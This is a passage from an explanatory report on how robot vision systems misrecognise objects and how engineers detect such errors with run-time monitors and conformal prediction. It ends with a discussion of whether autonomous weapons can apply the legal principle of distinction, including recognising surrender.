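The paper's own method did best in every row, but it reported little more than a quarter of the unknown objects as unknown in the larger test. It either mislabeled the rest or missed them completely. A robot would leave a missed pill bottle on the table, but it might put one mislabeled as a can in the recycling.

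The method assumes that the features of known objects form dense clusters and that unknown objects fall in the sparse regions between them. During training, it creates artificial examples of unknown objects and pushes them into those regions. This should help with an object that resembles nothing in the training pictures, but it is less likely to help with a white pill bottle, whose features may lie well inside the cluster for cans.

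The detector's results also depend strongly on a setting that controls how the software estimates density. With the setting at 0.3, it recognised only 0.3% of unknown objects as unknown in the smaller test. At 0.8, the value used in the published comparison, it recognised 56%. At 0.9 it recognised 73%, but was less accurate on the categories it knew only by name. Su and colleagues report these trials on the same test they use to compare their method with others, so their reported advantage may be somewhat too large.

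Recognising more unknown objects doesn't always mean mislabelling fewer. Changing another setting, this one for the artificial examples, raised the share of unknown objects that the detector recognised as unknown from 56% to 71%, but the number given a familiar label also rose, from 2,142 to 2,487. A maker who quotes only the first figure would hide the increase in mislabelling, the error that matters most to someone whose medicine has disappeared.

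Open-vocabulary detectors that need a list of names also frequently produce false positives when a new object appears, according to Allgeuer and colleagues. Their system needs no list, but it must choose among roughly 43,000 nouns. To name a cardboard box of jelly mix, it has to recognise the package design or read the brand name, often from a small or slanted image.

### Changes in the wording of a request

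Nwankwo and colleagues wrote 515 requests for objects in images from robots in tunnels, mines, forests, streets and offices. Each request had a full description, such as "a tunnel ventilation fan on the ceiling", a short name, such as "ventilation fan", and a version that added "a photo of" to the description. SAM 3 had the largest drop they measured after a change of wording, which occurred when they added "a photo of".

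Detectors with similar average scores can differ in how often wording affects their results. With the full descriptions, SAM 3 scored 41.7 and another detector, OmDet-Turbo, scored 43.1. But OmDet-Turbo found 24.3% of the objects under all three wordings, ten times SAM 3's share. When SAM 3 did find an object under every wording, its boxes were nearly identical. Its usual failure was therefore to report nothing, which a robot could easily mistake for proof that the object wasn't there.

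Gladkova and colleagues explain why long prompts disrupt some detectors more than others. In detectors like SAM 3, the prompt helps determine whether the network reports an object at all. These networks were trained on short noun phrases, so a long description can suppress detections. Other systems draw boxes first and then compare each box with a list of names. Extra words shift all the similarity scores by similar amounts, so the same name usually still scores highest.

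Their experiment supports this. On 500 images, they tried 15 phrasings, from "car" to "a detailed high-resolution photo of a car". On driving scenes, WildDet3D, which processes the prompt before detecting anything, fell from 18.6 AP with plain names to 5.4 with detailed phrases. A detector that draws boxes before using the prompt changed by at most 1.7 AP. However, WildDet3D builds on SAM 3, so the large drops in the two studies are not independent evidence about detectors that process the prompt first in general.

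SAM3-Lite, a variant of SAM 3 with a different text-processing component, found 84.7% of the objects under all three of Nwankwo and colleagues' wordings. This suggests that much of SAM 3's weakness comes from how it processes text. Longer prompts also sometimes help. One version of the detector YOLOE scored 27.4 with full descriptions and 18.8 with short names.

Some requests fail because they require the detector to work out which object the person means. Nwankwo and colleagues show four detectors failing to mark a clearly visible calibration target, a board used for adjusting cameras, when given the request "an object suitable for sensor calibration". Asking a kitchen robot for "something to cut bread with" is the same kind of request. Rephrasing it as "knife" might help, but the person would then be doing part of the recognition.

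### Background and habit in place of the object

Training reinforces the use of any clue that predicts the label, including clues unrelated to the object. Suppose a white cylinder has a shape that fits a cup and a pill bottle equally well, and 19 of 20 such objects in the training kitchen were cups. The output with the lowest average loss is 0.95 for "cup". In a bathroom cabinet where 19 of 20 white cylinders are pill bottles, the same network would still output 0.95 for "cup" and be wrong about 19 of them. If the training pictures showed the cups beside a sink, the network could also learn to use the sink as evidence for "cup".

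Gladkova and colleagues found signs that detectors overuse certain names. They recorded the names detectors gave to objects that had been located well. One detector used "table" and "shelves" too often, and another overused "chair", a common category in indoor training collections. Across all detectors and test collections, detectors labelled 22% of storage furniture and 15% of seats as tables, but labelled at most 6% of tables as any other single kind of object. If shapes alone had caused the confusion, the errors would probably have been more equal in both directions.

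Besides habit, cropping may explain some of the errors. Some of the detectors named an object from a rectangular cut-out of the image, and a cut-out around a chair often includes part of a table, so the network may have correctly recognised the table instead of the chair. Many other errors were confusions between similar names, such as "armchair" and "sofa chair". When objects were sorted into nine broad groups, such as vehicles, seating and storage, only 15% of the confusions were between objects from different groups. Detectors put about 97% of the vehicles and people they had located accurately in the correct group. But they labelled 12% of barricades as people, an error that would make a car stop and wait for a barrier to move.

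Vision-language-action models can learn habitual movements from demonstrations that are all alike. Epoch AI describes a possible case in which a robot from the company Physical Intelligence unlocked a door and a lockbox with a key. The robot turned the key the right way without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that its developers had trained it on those locks. A person watching the robot open the same lock would not notice such a habit, but a lock mounted at another angle would probably expose it.

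In a related failure, robots can ignore part of an instruction, as when Lee and colleagues' robots treated "my cup" as any cup. Robots may not reliably follow even much simpler instructions. Epoch AI reports that a bed-making robot from Galaxea AI achieved 78% instruction accuracy in surroundings that appeared controlled.

Engineers can test for both failures by changing one thing at a time. They can leave the table as it is and ask for the fork instead of the knife. If the robot still picks up the knife, it has ignored the instruction. They can then ask for the knife again, after swapping it with the fork or removing it. A robot that reaches for the knife's old position has learned the position, however often it succeeds in ordinary trials. The same tests help separate recognition from control, because a robot that reaches for the correct object and drops it has a control fault.

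### Deliberate deception

People can also cause recognition failures deliberately, with camouflage that hides an object, a decoy that resembles one, or a pattern designed to mislead a network. Some of these patterns would not mislead a person. Researchers have shown for more than a decade that such deception works on image-recognition networks, including with physical objects in front of a camera.

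A low error rate gives little protection against an opponent. Suppose a detector mislabels one object in 1,000 in ordinary use. Someone who discovers which object it mislabels can place that object in front of the robot every time, raising the error rate in those encounters to 100%. The test result depends on test conditions being representative of those the robot will meet, and an opponent deliberately makes them unrepresentative. *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, by Thierauf and Scheutz, describes an earlier classification of robot failures that separates disturbances caused by an opponent from ordinary ones such as wear and tear.

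The risk from deception depends mostly on who would gain from it. Few people have a reason to disguise a pill bottle to fool a dishwashing robot, but a thief might want to mislead a security robot, and an army has a strong reason to mislead an enemy's weapons. Deception that works in a laboratory may fail from another angle, in different light or on another network. But if all of a manufacturer's robots run the same network, a trick that works on one will probably work on many.

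### Failures of robots at work

Laboratory tests can isolate recognition errors, but records of working robots usually mix them with other failures. Epoch AI assessed 14 tasks in 2026, using demonstrations, company claims, papers and interviews.

| Stage of development | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Early research | Assembling furniture, cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in the laboratory | Connecting cables in a computer, inserting small objects, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash |
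| Validated in the laboratory | Sorting packages, folding laundry, tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment | Transporting a person through a building, delivering food |
| Commercial use | Picking and placing goods, navigating underwater |

Epoch AI identifies transfer to new objects and places as the main obstacle to wider use. It does not count recognition errors separately, which would be hard to do. In one of its examples, a company's humanoid robot sometimes poured water onto a plant's leaves instead of the soil. The robot may have failed to distinguish the plant from the pot, or it may have recognised both and aimed badly, and a video isn't enough to tell which.

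In other cases, the evidence suggests that something other than recognition caused the failure. Physical Intelligence reports that its robot successfully folds t-shirts and shorts 95% of the time, but harder items such as jeans only 75% of the time. Jeans are not especially hard to recognise, so the difference more likely comes from the difficulty of handling heavy cloth. Another company's robot can take a trash bag out of a building but can't close the bag, because it has only one arm.

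Package sorting depends more directly on recognition. A humanoid robot made by Figure handled cardboard boxes quickly and roughly, but treated plastic packages more gently and spread them out so that a scanner could read the barcode. Figure claimed 95% accuracy in an uncut, hour-long demonstration. That percentage doesn't separate errors where the robot mistook a box for a plastic package from errors where it recognised the package but handled it clumsily. The demonstration also included no types of package that were new to the robot.

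A robot's success at navigation is weak evidence that it can name objects. Epoch AI attributes this success partly to the task's tolerance for error, since a robot crossing a room can be 10 centimetres off course without harm, but one reaching for a glass cannot. A delivery robot often needs to know only that something is in its way, not what it is. Even so, wheeled delivery robots occasionally get stuck, sometimes in the middle of a road.

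Some evidence suggests that robots can cope with new homes. Physical Intelligence trained a tidying robot on data from about 104 homes. In unfamiliar homes, it performed nearly as well as a version trained on data from the test homes, although it often failed on its first attempt. According to Epoch AI, nobody has tested harder changes, such as dried food on plates or a nearly full dishwasher. Both would complicate recognition because the robot would have to judge the condition of a familiar object.

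The underwater vehicle Sentry, which surveys the deep sea for scientists, has a much longer record. Thierauf and Scheutz analysed reports from dives 300 to 750, which covered about 5,400 hours of operation. They counted any departure from the plan as a failure event, even if the vehicle or its operators recovered from it.

| Outcome | Dives | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No problems | 253 | 56.9% |
| Departed from the plan but completed the mission | 168 | 37.8% |
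| Aborted | 24 | 5.4% |

The same 445 dives therefore had a success rate of about 95% or a failure rate of 43%, depending on what counts as failure. Two language models sorted the written reports and agreed on 264 of 387 classifications, and the researchers settled the other 123. The models' 32% disagreement rate is a reason to treat fine distinctions in the results with caution.

Thierauf and Scheutz sort causes of failure into hardware, software, the environment and human error. Hardware faults, such as flooded sensors and failed motors, were the most common but not a majority. In one dive, a methane sensor attached to the outside of Sentry caused so much drag that the vehicle wandered off its survey lines. Better recognition would not have prevented this problem of hardware and control.

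The classification has no separate category for recognition errors. If Sentry mistook a ridge for open water and touched the seabed, an analyst might blame the software that misread the sensor data or the environment that contained the ridge. Such errors may be rare in these dives because a survey vehicle mostly follows planned lines and seldom has to identify objects. Sentry's record is good evidence about how machines break down far from a repair shop, but it is little help in estimating how often a kitchen robot would confuse a cup with a pill bottle.

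To separate recognition errors from other failures, investigators need a record of the software's output at each moment and the action that followed. The NTSB had such a record for the Tempe crash, so it could trace the changing labels, the faulty predictions of movement and the delay in braking. In the Cruise crash in San Francisco, the taxi pulled over because its software got the type of collision wrong, not because it misidentified an object. A report that listed only "software" as the cause would make these two crashes look alike, although preventing them required different changes.

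## How a robot can detect its own recognition errors

If a robot at work labels a white cylinder "can" and puts it in the recycling, nobody tells it whether the label was right, so it cannot count its errors as a tester does. Engineers can add a run-time monitor, a program that checks the recognition software while the robot works and warns when indirect signs suggest an error.

A robot can use a record of earlier mistakes to predict new ones. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) describes monitors that learn from images on which a recognition network succeeded or failed, and predict its failures on new images. Another system used a robot's earlier visits to a place to predict how well its pedestrian detector would work there, and allowed the robot to drive itself only if the predicted performance was good enough. These methods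 need past failures that resemble the next one, which a kitchen robot won't have for a kind of bottle it has never seen.

### Distance from familiar objects

A monitor can measure how far an object's features lie from those of the training examples. Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, add this test, called PLUM, to an existing detector without retraining it. PLUM averages the detector's internal features inside an object's box and measures the distance from this average to the typical features of the nearest known category, allowing for their normal variation. It then ranks this distance against those of familiar objects from the training pictures and flags the object as unknown if it is among the most unusual 5%. In one picture, the detector labelled a giraffe "horse" with a confidence score of 0.96, but only about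 0.2% of comparable familiar objects were as unusual as the giraffe.

The false-alarm rate for a given kind of box depends on which other boxes it is compared with. With one threshold for every box, the rate on a collection of everyday photographs was 5% overall but ranged from 0.05% to 20.1% depending on the size of the box and whether it touched the edge of the image. PLUM compares each box only with others of similar size and edge contact, which narrowed the range to 0.8–7.5%.

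How well a robot detects unfamiliar objects also depends on which layer of the detector supplies the features. The last layers only separate the detector's known categories, so training doesn't reward keeping other information. On the same photographs, software using features from the last general-purpose layer scored a familiar object as more familiar than an unknown one 93% of the time. With features from a layer just before the class scores, the figure was 65%, compared with 50% by chance. Much of the evidence that a pill bottle isn't a can may therefore be lost before the detector produces a label.

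With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar objects, PLUM's test also accepted 14–44% of unknown objects, depending on the image collections. A test using only the detector's confidence score accepted 72–81%. Some of PLUM's success may come from differences between the collections, since the familiar and unknown objects came from different ones. To check this, the researchers also scored patches of background with no detected object. In one of the four comparisons, PLUM could partly distinguish the collections using only the background.

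PLUM misses unknown objects that closely resemble familiar ones, such as a zebra that passed as a horse. A white pill bottle could likewise pass as a can. PLUM is also unsuited to catching confusion between known categories, because it measures an object's distance to the nearest category, whatever label the detector chose. A knife labelled "spatula" passes if its features are typical of knives. PLUM tests only objects that the detector has put a box around. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), a test collection for such monitors, therefore counts unknown objects that the detector overlooked separately from those it gave a familiar label.

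When unknown objects are rare, most of the monitor's warnings will be false. If 10 of 1,000 objects are unknown, and the monitor warns about 5% of familiar objects and 76% of unknown ones, only 13% of its warnings are correct. Researchers often compare monitors using a measure that averages over all possible thresholds, but *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) points out that a monitor in use has only one threshold, and its owner has to deal with the false alarms it produces at that threshold.

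Allgeuer and colleagues' tabletop robot can find objects that an ordinary detector would overlook, because it looks for anything added to the empty table. The researchers photographed the empty workspace 7,500 times, turning the robot's head and varying the light. A network learned from these pictures to reconstruct the camera's view without any objects, so an object shows up wherever the reconstruction differs from the camera image. Grey and white objects often produced too faint a difference, so the network also learned to mark objects directly. On additional test images, the system found and correctly named up to 82.6% of objects. It works only in a workspace it has learned, and it could mistake a new tablecloth for an object.

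### Disagreement between models

Engineers can also train several networks separately on the same task, forming an ensemble, and treat disagreement among them as a warning. The networks' answers tend to differ more on difficult or unfamiliar images. Rahman and colleagues report that ensembles have repeatedly estimated uncertainty well, but running several networks at once takes a lot of computing power.

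*SAM3-O2D2* (Görnhardt, Bartels and Fingscheidt, 2026) uses a single large model, SAM 3, to check what a detector reports. When the detector reports a cow, the software prompts SAM 3 with the word "cow". If SAM 3 finds no cow in roughly the same place, the software flags the object as unknown. In one example, the detector had mistaken an elephant for a cow.

The table gives the share of unknown objects that were wrongly accepted as familiar when each threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar objects. PASCAL-VOC contains everyday photographs and BDD100K contains driving scenes.

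| Familiar objects from | Unknown objects from | Confidence score alone | PLUM | Check by SAM 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL-VOC | COCO | 72% | 44% | 7% |
| PASCAL-VOC | OpenImages | 75% | 29% | 17% |
| BDD100K | COCO | 81% | 24% | 5% |
| BDD100K | OpenImages | 79% | 14% | 5% |

The last column is not strictly comparable with the others, because Görnhardt and colleagues used a different detector and at most 400 images from each collection. The SAM 3 check may also work less well in a real kitchen. The test objects were unknown to the detector, but SAM 3's much broader training probably included most of them. Results also varied with object size. In the comparison of PASCAL-VOC with COCO, 3.7% of large unknown objects passed, compared with 21.7% of small ones.

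Unlike PLUM, this check uses the detector's label, so it might also catch a cup labelled "bowl", although the test did not measure that. It can't catch an object the detector failed to report, because there is then no label to use as a prompt. It also fails when both models make the same mistake, which is more likely if they share training data, as when one detector learns from labels that the other helped to produce. On a crowded table, if the detector labels a pill bottle "cup" and a real cup stands partly in front of it, SAM 3 may find the real cup and appear to confirm the wrong label. In the main test, familiar and unknown objects never appeared in the same picture.

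### Consistency over time and between sensors

Objects do not normally vanish for a tenth of a second or change into something else, so a monitor described by Rahman and colleagues follows each detected object from frame to frame and treats a gap in the sequence as a probable miss. The monitor also uses two side-by-side cameras. It calculates where an object detected in the left camera's image should appear in the right camera's, and flags a possible miss if the detector reports nothing there. Another system compares the road area marked by a camera network with the road edges measured by a lidar.

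In the Tempe crash, Uber's software had changed its label for the woman twice by 4.2 seconds before impact, and its emergency response began only at 1.2 seconds. A monitor that counted label changes could have raised a warning about three seconds sooner. But one crash does not show how often labels change harmlessly in ordinary traffic, so the false-alarm rate of such a monitor is unknown.

Comparing labels across frames or cameras does not reveal an error that is the same in all of them. If a robot labels a white pill bottle as a can in every frame from both cameras, the labels agree. Comparing different kinds of sensors is more informative because a camera and a lidar usually fail for different reasons, but this advantage is easy to overestimate.

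Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 1% of obstacles. If their misses are independent, both sensors miss 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%, of obstacles. If instead half of each sensor's misses have a shared cause, such as fog, that cause makes both sensors miss the same 0.5% of obstacles, and independent misses add only about 0.0025%.

| Share of each sensor's misses with a common cause | Obstacles that both sensors miss | Per 10,000 obstacles |
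|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 1 |
| 10% | 0.11% | 11 |
| 50% | 0.50% | 50 |
| All | 1% | 100 |

If the two sensors share half their misses, the second sensor removes only half of the errors instead of 99%. Even if they share only 10%, joint misses are about eleven times as common as they would be if the sensors failed independently. Comparing the sensors cannot reveal these joint misses, because both report a clear path.

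In practice, different sensors often fail from the same cause. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found that strong light can overexpose a camera and saturate a lidar at the same time, which significantly increased safety violations in its tests. Cameras and lidar can also both miss glass.

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also covers faults that the surroundings don't cause. Software that combines measurements from several sensors often assumes that the sensors fail independently. This is reasonable when the sun blinds a camera and a radar keeps working, but the assumption can fail when a software delay corrupts the data before the measurements are combined. A sensor knocked slightly out of position can also put objects in the wrong place while seeming to work normally.

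Sensors may not be equally good substitutes for each other. In the 2025 tests, the driving software could use the lidar to correct for a shifted camera, but a shifted lidar was among the faults most likely to cause a dangerous failure.

### Monitors of the robot's actions

A vision-language-action model outputs no label to check, but its movements can show that something is wrong. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, describes a monitor called Sentinel for robots that learned from demonstrations. Such a robot plans a short sequence of movements, carries out the first few and then plans again, so successive plans overlap in time. The robots in these experiments choose partly at random among good movements, so Sentinel samples many possible plans at each step and compares them with the previous step's samples over the period they share. If the robot keeps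 switching between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right, the differences add up, and Sentinel raises a warning when their total exceeds a threshold set from earlier successful runs.

This signal often misses a robot that steadily does the wrong thing, catching only 44% of such failures in simulation. Sentinel therefore also uses a model that can interpret images and text to judge whether the robot is making progress. The model receives a video of the attempt, a description of the task and the time limit. Together, the two checks caught 93% of these failures, although the false alarm rate rose by 7 percentage points. When the model received a single image instead of video, it reported a failure in every successful run of a box-closing task.

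In trials where a real robot had to push a chair under a table, Sentinel caught all 10 failed runs and raised a false alarm in one of 10 successful runs. With only 10 failures, its true miss rate could be as high as 26%. *ActProbe* (2026) uses two simpler signals, the consistency of successive plans and the size of the planned movements, and reports that these are enough to anticipate failures.

Agia's experiments also show that an unfamiliar scene doesn't always cause a failure. In one test, the robot closed boxes of unfamiliar sizes in 41% of its attempts. Three monitors that compared the scene with earlier successful runs raised an alarm in every successful attempt, and an owner would soon switch off a monitor with so many false alarms. The monitor that checked whether the robot's plans stayed consistent raised no alarm in 93% of the successful attempts and caught 99% of the failures.

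But a robot can complete a movement smoothly with the wrong object. If it places a pill bottle neatly in the dishwasher, its plans are consistent and the table is getting clearer. Only the video check could detect the mistake, and only if the model it uses recognised the bottle. Sentinel also detects failures as they happen instead of predicting them. Its mathematical guarantee, which comes from conformal prediction, limits false alarms but doesn't ensure that it catches failures.

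### Conformal prediction step by step

Conformal prediction replaces a single label with a set of labels, and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2025), in *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception*, give the general formula. With 99 calibration examples and a 5% error target, it works like this:

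1. Engineers collect 99 labelled pictures that the network did not train on.
2. For each picture, they calculate a score for how badly the network's output fits the true label. A simple choice is 1 minus the share that the network gave to that label, so a cup with a "cup" share of 0.84 scores 0.16.
3. They sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest. The position of the threshold is the number of examples plus one, times the target coverage, rounded up if necessary. Here that is 100 × 0.95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score.
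4. For a new picture, the software calculates the same score for every possible label and keeps each label whose score does not exceed the threshold.

If the 95th smallest score is 0.90, the software keeps every label with a share of at least 0.10. A picture with shares of 0.84 for cup, 0.11 for bowl and 0.04 for can gets the set "cup or bowl". If the score were 0.80 instead, the minimum share would be 0.20 and the set would contain only "cup". The robot can act when the set has one label or when the same action suits every label in it. Otherwise, it can abstain.

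The guarantee comes from ranking the new picture's true score together with the 99 old ones. If the new picture is of the same kind as the old ones, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The score therefore has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95, in which case the set contains the true label.

This assumes exchangeability, meaning that every order of the 100 examples is equally likely. The network can be inaccurate or badly calibrated, since a poor network produces larger sets. But the argument fails if old and new examples differ systematically, for instance if the 99 pictures come from a sunny showroom and the next one from a dim kitchen. It also fails for an unknown object, because the true label is not among those the software can return.

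The 95% is an average over possible calibration collections as well as new pictures. Any one collection of 99 pictures can give a threshold that is too low or too high, but in about nine of ten collections the true coverage will be between 91% and 98%. A 5% target needs at least 19 examples, because with 18 the threshold would be the 19th smallest score, which does not exist. Agia set the threshold for the real chair-pushing robot from only 10 successful runs, which by the same formula can support a false-alarm limit of 9% at best.

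An average can also hide poor results for a rare category. Suppose 900 of 1,000 objects are ordinary dishes and 100 are pill bottles. If the sets contain the right label for 99% of the dishes and 59% of the bottles, the overall coverage is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 59%, or 95%. The maker can truthfully claim 95% coverage, although the sets omit the right label for 41 of the 100 bottles and 9 of the 900 dishes. This can easily happen if the training data included few bottles and the network therefore tends to give the bottle label a low share.

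One remedy is to calibrate each category separately, so that the software compares a score for "pill bottle" only with the scores of real pill bottles. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that this gives a guarantee for each category if old and new examples are exchangeable within that category. A robot with 50 categories would need at least 950 calibration examples for a 5% error target, and far more to keep the prediction sets reasonably small. The guarantee for pill bottles would still be an average over bottles in good and bad light.

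Using the same safety margin everywhere can also make a robot needlessly cautious. In simulations of robots moving through buildings, standard conformal prediction kept every path the same extra distance from obstacles. Kumar and colleagues trained a small network to widen the margin in tight places and narrow it in open ones. With the network, robots reached their goal in 91.5% of trials, compared with 87.8% with the fixed margin. Their paths were 4.5% longer than those planned without a margin, while the fixed margin made paths 12.2% longer.

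### Keeping the guarantee when conditions change

Several recent methods try to preserve the guarantee under distribution shift. An older method gives more weight to calibration pictures that resemble the new ones. It works if pictures that look the same still have the same labels, and if engineers know exactly how much more or less often each kind of picture occurs in the new place. In practice, nobody knows these ratios for a new kitchen.

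*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) uses unlabelled pictures from the new place instead. It calculates an upper limit on how much the shift can reduce coverage, then weights the old examples to lower that limit. In experiments this significantly reduced the loss of coverage, but it did not restore the original guarantee.

Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, let the network label the new pictures and recalibrate on these guesses. They prove a minimum coverage that holds if objects within each category change in appearance by no more than a known amount. In tests on handwritten digits and small photographs, the method lost less coverage but returned larger sets of labels. A household robot would face much more varied changes than those in the tests.

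The method for moving robots in *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a measurable quantity, such as traffic density, describes how conditions have changed. A model generates artificial examples for the current density, and the software recalibrates on them. Engineers must also supply a limit on how far these examples differ from reality. The method kept its promised coverage in simulation, but it predicts the movements of other road users rather than identifying them. Rahaman and colleagues also note that methods that keep adjusting their threshold during use guarantee coverage only on average over time. A robot using such a method could therefore meet its yearly target and still be wrong for most of one foggy evening.

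If pictures from two places look the same but their correct labels differ, no mathematical method can detect the change in labels from the pictures alone. In the earlier example, identical-looking white cylinders were mostly cups in the training kitchen and mostly pill bottles in a bathroom cabinet. Someone therefore has to label a sample from the new place, and the guarantee then lasts until conditions change again.

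### A warning needs time and a safe fallback

Rahman and colleagues list three responses that a warning can trigger: a switch to a simpler but safer system, a handover to a person, or a fail-safe mode such as stopping. Because the warning does not correct the error itself, it prevents harm only if one of these responses is safe in the situation and can take effect in time.

A robot has to detect a recognition error early enough to complete its fallback. Görnhardt and colleagues' check takes about 0.1 seconds per image on a powerful graphics processor. A car at 45 mph travels 2 metres in that time and needs another 29 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 metres per second squared, so the check has to start at least 31 metres from the obstacle. The video model in Agia's experiments, first published in 2024, took 14 seconds on average to respond, during which the same car would travel 280 metres.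 That delay is also too long for a robot arm that is already tipping a pill bottle into the trash. Newer models may be faster.

False alarms also matter more when the fallback interrupts the robot's work. If a monitor tests ten images a second and has an independent 5% chance of wrongly flagging each one, it has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm in any given second. A delivery robot that stopped each time would hardly move. Sentinel avoids this by setting its threshold on the total score for a whole run, which limits false alarms per run rather than per moment. If there is time, engineers can also require several warnings in a row before the robot responds.

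Handing control to a person takes longer than stopping, because the person has to notice the warning, understand the scene and decide what to do. In the Tempe crash, the person responsible for taking over was looking away until one second before impact.

A fallback such as pulling over may depend on the sensors that have just failed. If fog hides a pedestrian from both the camera and the lidar, it may also hide a car parked where the vehicle would stop. Slowing down while the sensors still work requires less recognition than finding a safe place to stop after they have failed.

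## Recognising lawful targets in war

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A monitor's warning helps only if it comes before the weapon strikes, because afterwards there is nothing left to stop or hand over. Correct labels are also not enough, because whether a person or object is a lawful target often depends on what is happening at that moment, much as the kitchen knife in the earlier example was a weapon only in the evening.

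### What the principle of distinction requires

The principle of distinction requires armed forces to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. It appears in Article 48 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also considers it customary law, which binds states that never ratified the Protocol, including the United States. The ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (March 2026 version) examines what the rule means for weapons that choose their own targets.

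An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A warship contributes by its nature. A hill can contribute by its location, a hotel by its use while troops are staying there, and a bridge by its purpose if enemy forces are about to cross it. Any object that does not meet both conditions is a civilian object, so the hotel becomes one again when the troops leave.

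Whether soldiers may lawfully attack a person depends on that person's conduct and physical condition. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in the fighting. In the ICRC's example, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base to help the enemy is taking a direct part, but one who steals them to sell for his own profit is not, and keeps his protection. Combatants gain protection when they surrender, or when wounds, sickness or unconsciousness leave them defenceless, and this can happen within seconds.

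An attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must presume that they are. The same presumption covers objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. Under Article 57, planners must do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. They must also call off an attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage.

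### Observation, recognition and judgement

The legal scholar Elliot Winter divides distinction into observation, recognition and judgement. Roughly, observation means sensing that something is there, and recognition means giving it a category, as the detectors described so far do. Judgement means deciding whether the law allows an attack on it. Four cases show how much each part contributes.

| | Observation | Recognition | Judgement |
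|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | A large armoured vehicle | "Tank", and whose it is | Normally a military objective by nature |
| Lorry | A vehicle on a road | "Lorry" | Depends on whom or what it is carrying now, and for whom |
| Armed farmer | A person in a field with a long object | "Person" and "rifle" | A civilian, unless taking a direct part in the fighting |
| Surrendering soldier | A person in uniform who is moving their arms | "Soldier", perhaps "arms raised" | Protected after clearly showing an intention to surrender |

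Correctly recognising a tank is most of what is needed to identify it as a lawful target, because few civilians own anything similar and a tank remains military equipment when it leaves the battlefield. Some judgement remains necessary, because a detector may label a burnt-out wreck "tank" even though attacking it would bring no military advantage.

It is much harder to tell whether a lorry is a lawful target. Suppose a detector finds every lorry of a certain model in an area and mislabels nothing, but only one in five of these lorries is carrying troops and the rest are carrying food or families. A weapon that attacks every lorry the detector finds will hit a civilian lorry four times out of five, even though the detector makes no recognition errors.

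The labels "person" and "rifle" are correct both for a farmer who carries a rifle to protect livestock and for a fighter without a uniform. An attacker might find out whether the person is a fighter by watching for longer, asking people who know the area, or seeing whether the person fires at anyone. Until then, the presumption of civilian status applies.

A correct label can even cause a robot to mistake a soldier who has surrendered for a lawful target. The soldier still wears an enemy uniform a second after surrendering, so a detector that outputs "enemy soldier" has recognised the uniform correctly.

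### Why correct labels may not be enough

The ICRC's objection begins with what the user of an autonomous weapon does not know. The user activates it without knowing which person or object will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where. From this the ICRC argues as follows:

1. People, not machines, must decide whether an attack is lawful, and they can only do so before they activate the weapon.
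2. They must therefore judge in advance every strike that the weapon could make, across the whole area and for as long as it is active.
3. The weapon attacks whatever fits its target profile, a general description such as a vehicle's shape, heat or speed. The advance judgement is sound only if everything that fits the profile is likely to keep the same legal status until the strike.
4. People's status changes too quickly for this, and so does the status of objects that are military only by use, location or purpose.
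5. States should therefore ban autonomous weapons that target people, and restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature.

Surrendering and wounded soldiers can be hard for a robot to recognise. Soldiers have no single agreed way of surrendering. Even a white flag is ambiguous, because some states, including Belgium and France, treat it as surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to talk. In sensor data, a soldier putting down a rifle to surrender may look very similar to one about to raise it and fire. A wounded soldier may lie still, gesture incoherently in pain, or move towards the enemy to get medical help, which could look like an advance.

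The ICRC also says that nobody can reduce such assessments to formulae or numbers for a target profile. This is a better objection to hand-written rules than to learned recognition. Nobody can write a rule for recognising a mug either, but a network can learn to recognise one from pictures. In principle, a developer could train a network on footage of people surrendering.

Suitable examples of surrender would be hard to find. Real surrenders are rarely filmed, and staged ones show actors who know what the system is meant to recognise. To show with 95% confidence that a weapon would attack fewer than 1% of surrendering people, testers would need about 300 independent surrenders without an error. Those surrenders would also have to resemble the ones in a future war, against an enemy whose uniforms, habits and gestures may differ. Marino and Tamburrini argue that a test cannot establish its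 own representativeness, and this problem is especially serious here. An enemy could also copy whatever gesture stops the weapon from attacking, or disguise its vehicles.

More examples cannot teach a network to tell two cases apart when they look the same. The two thieves at the military base differ only in what they plan to do with the weapons. A network could learn only how common each answer was, as with the identical white cylinders in the kitchen and the bathroom, and soldiers may not kill someone just because most people who look like that are fighters.

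Robert Sparrow, a philosopher whom the ICRC cites on surrender, takes a less absolute position. In *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), he suggests that a weapon unable to recognise surrender may still be ethical to use if its targets have little opportunity to surrender between launch and impact. An artillery shell in flight for 30 seconds, for example, cannot recognise surrender either. Sparrow is concerned about weapons that operate for a long time or with a high degree of autonomy, because people they encounter may have surrendered well after the launch. On this view, a weapon that searches for two hours needs to be able to recognise surrender.

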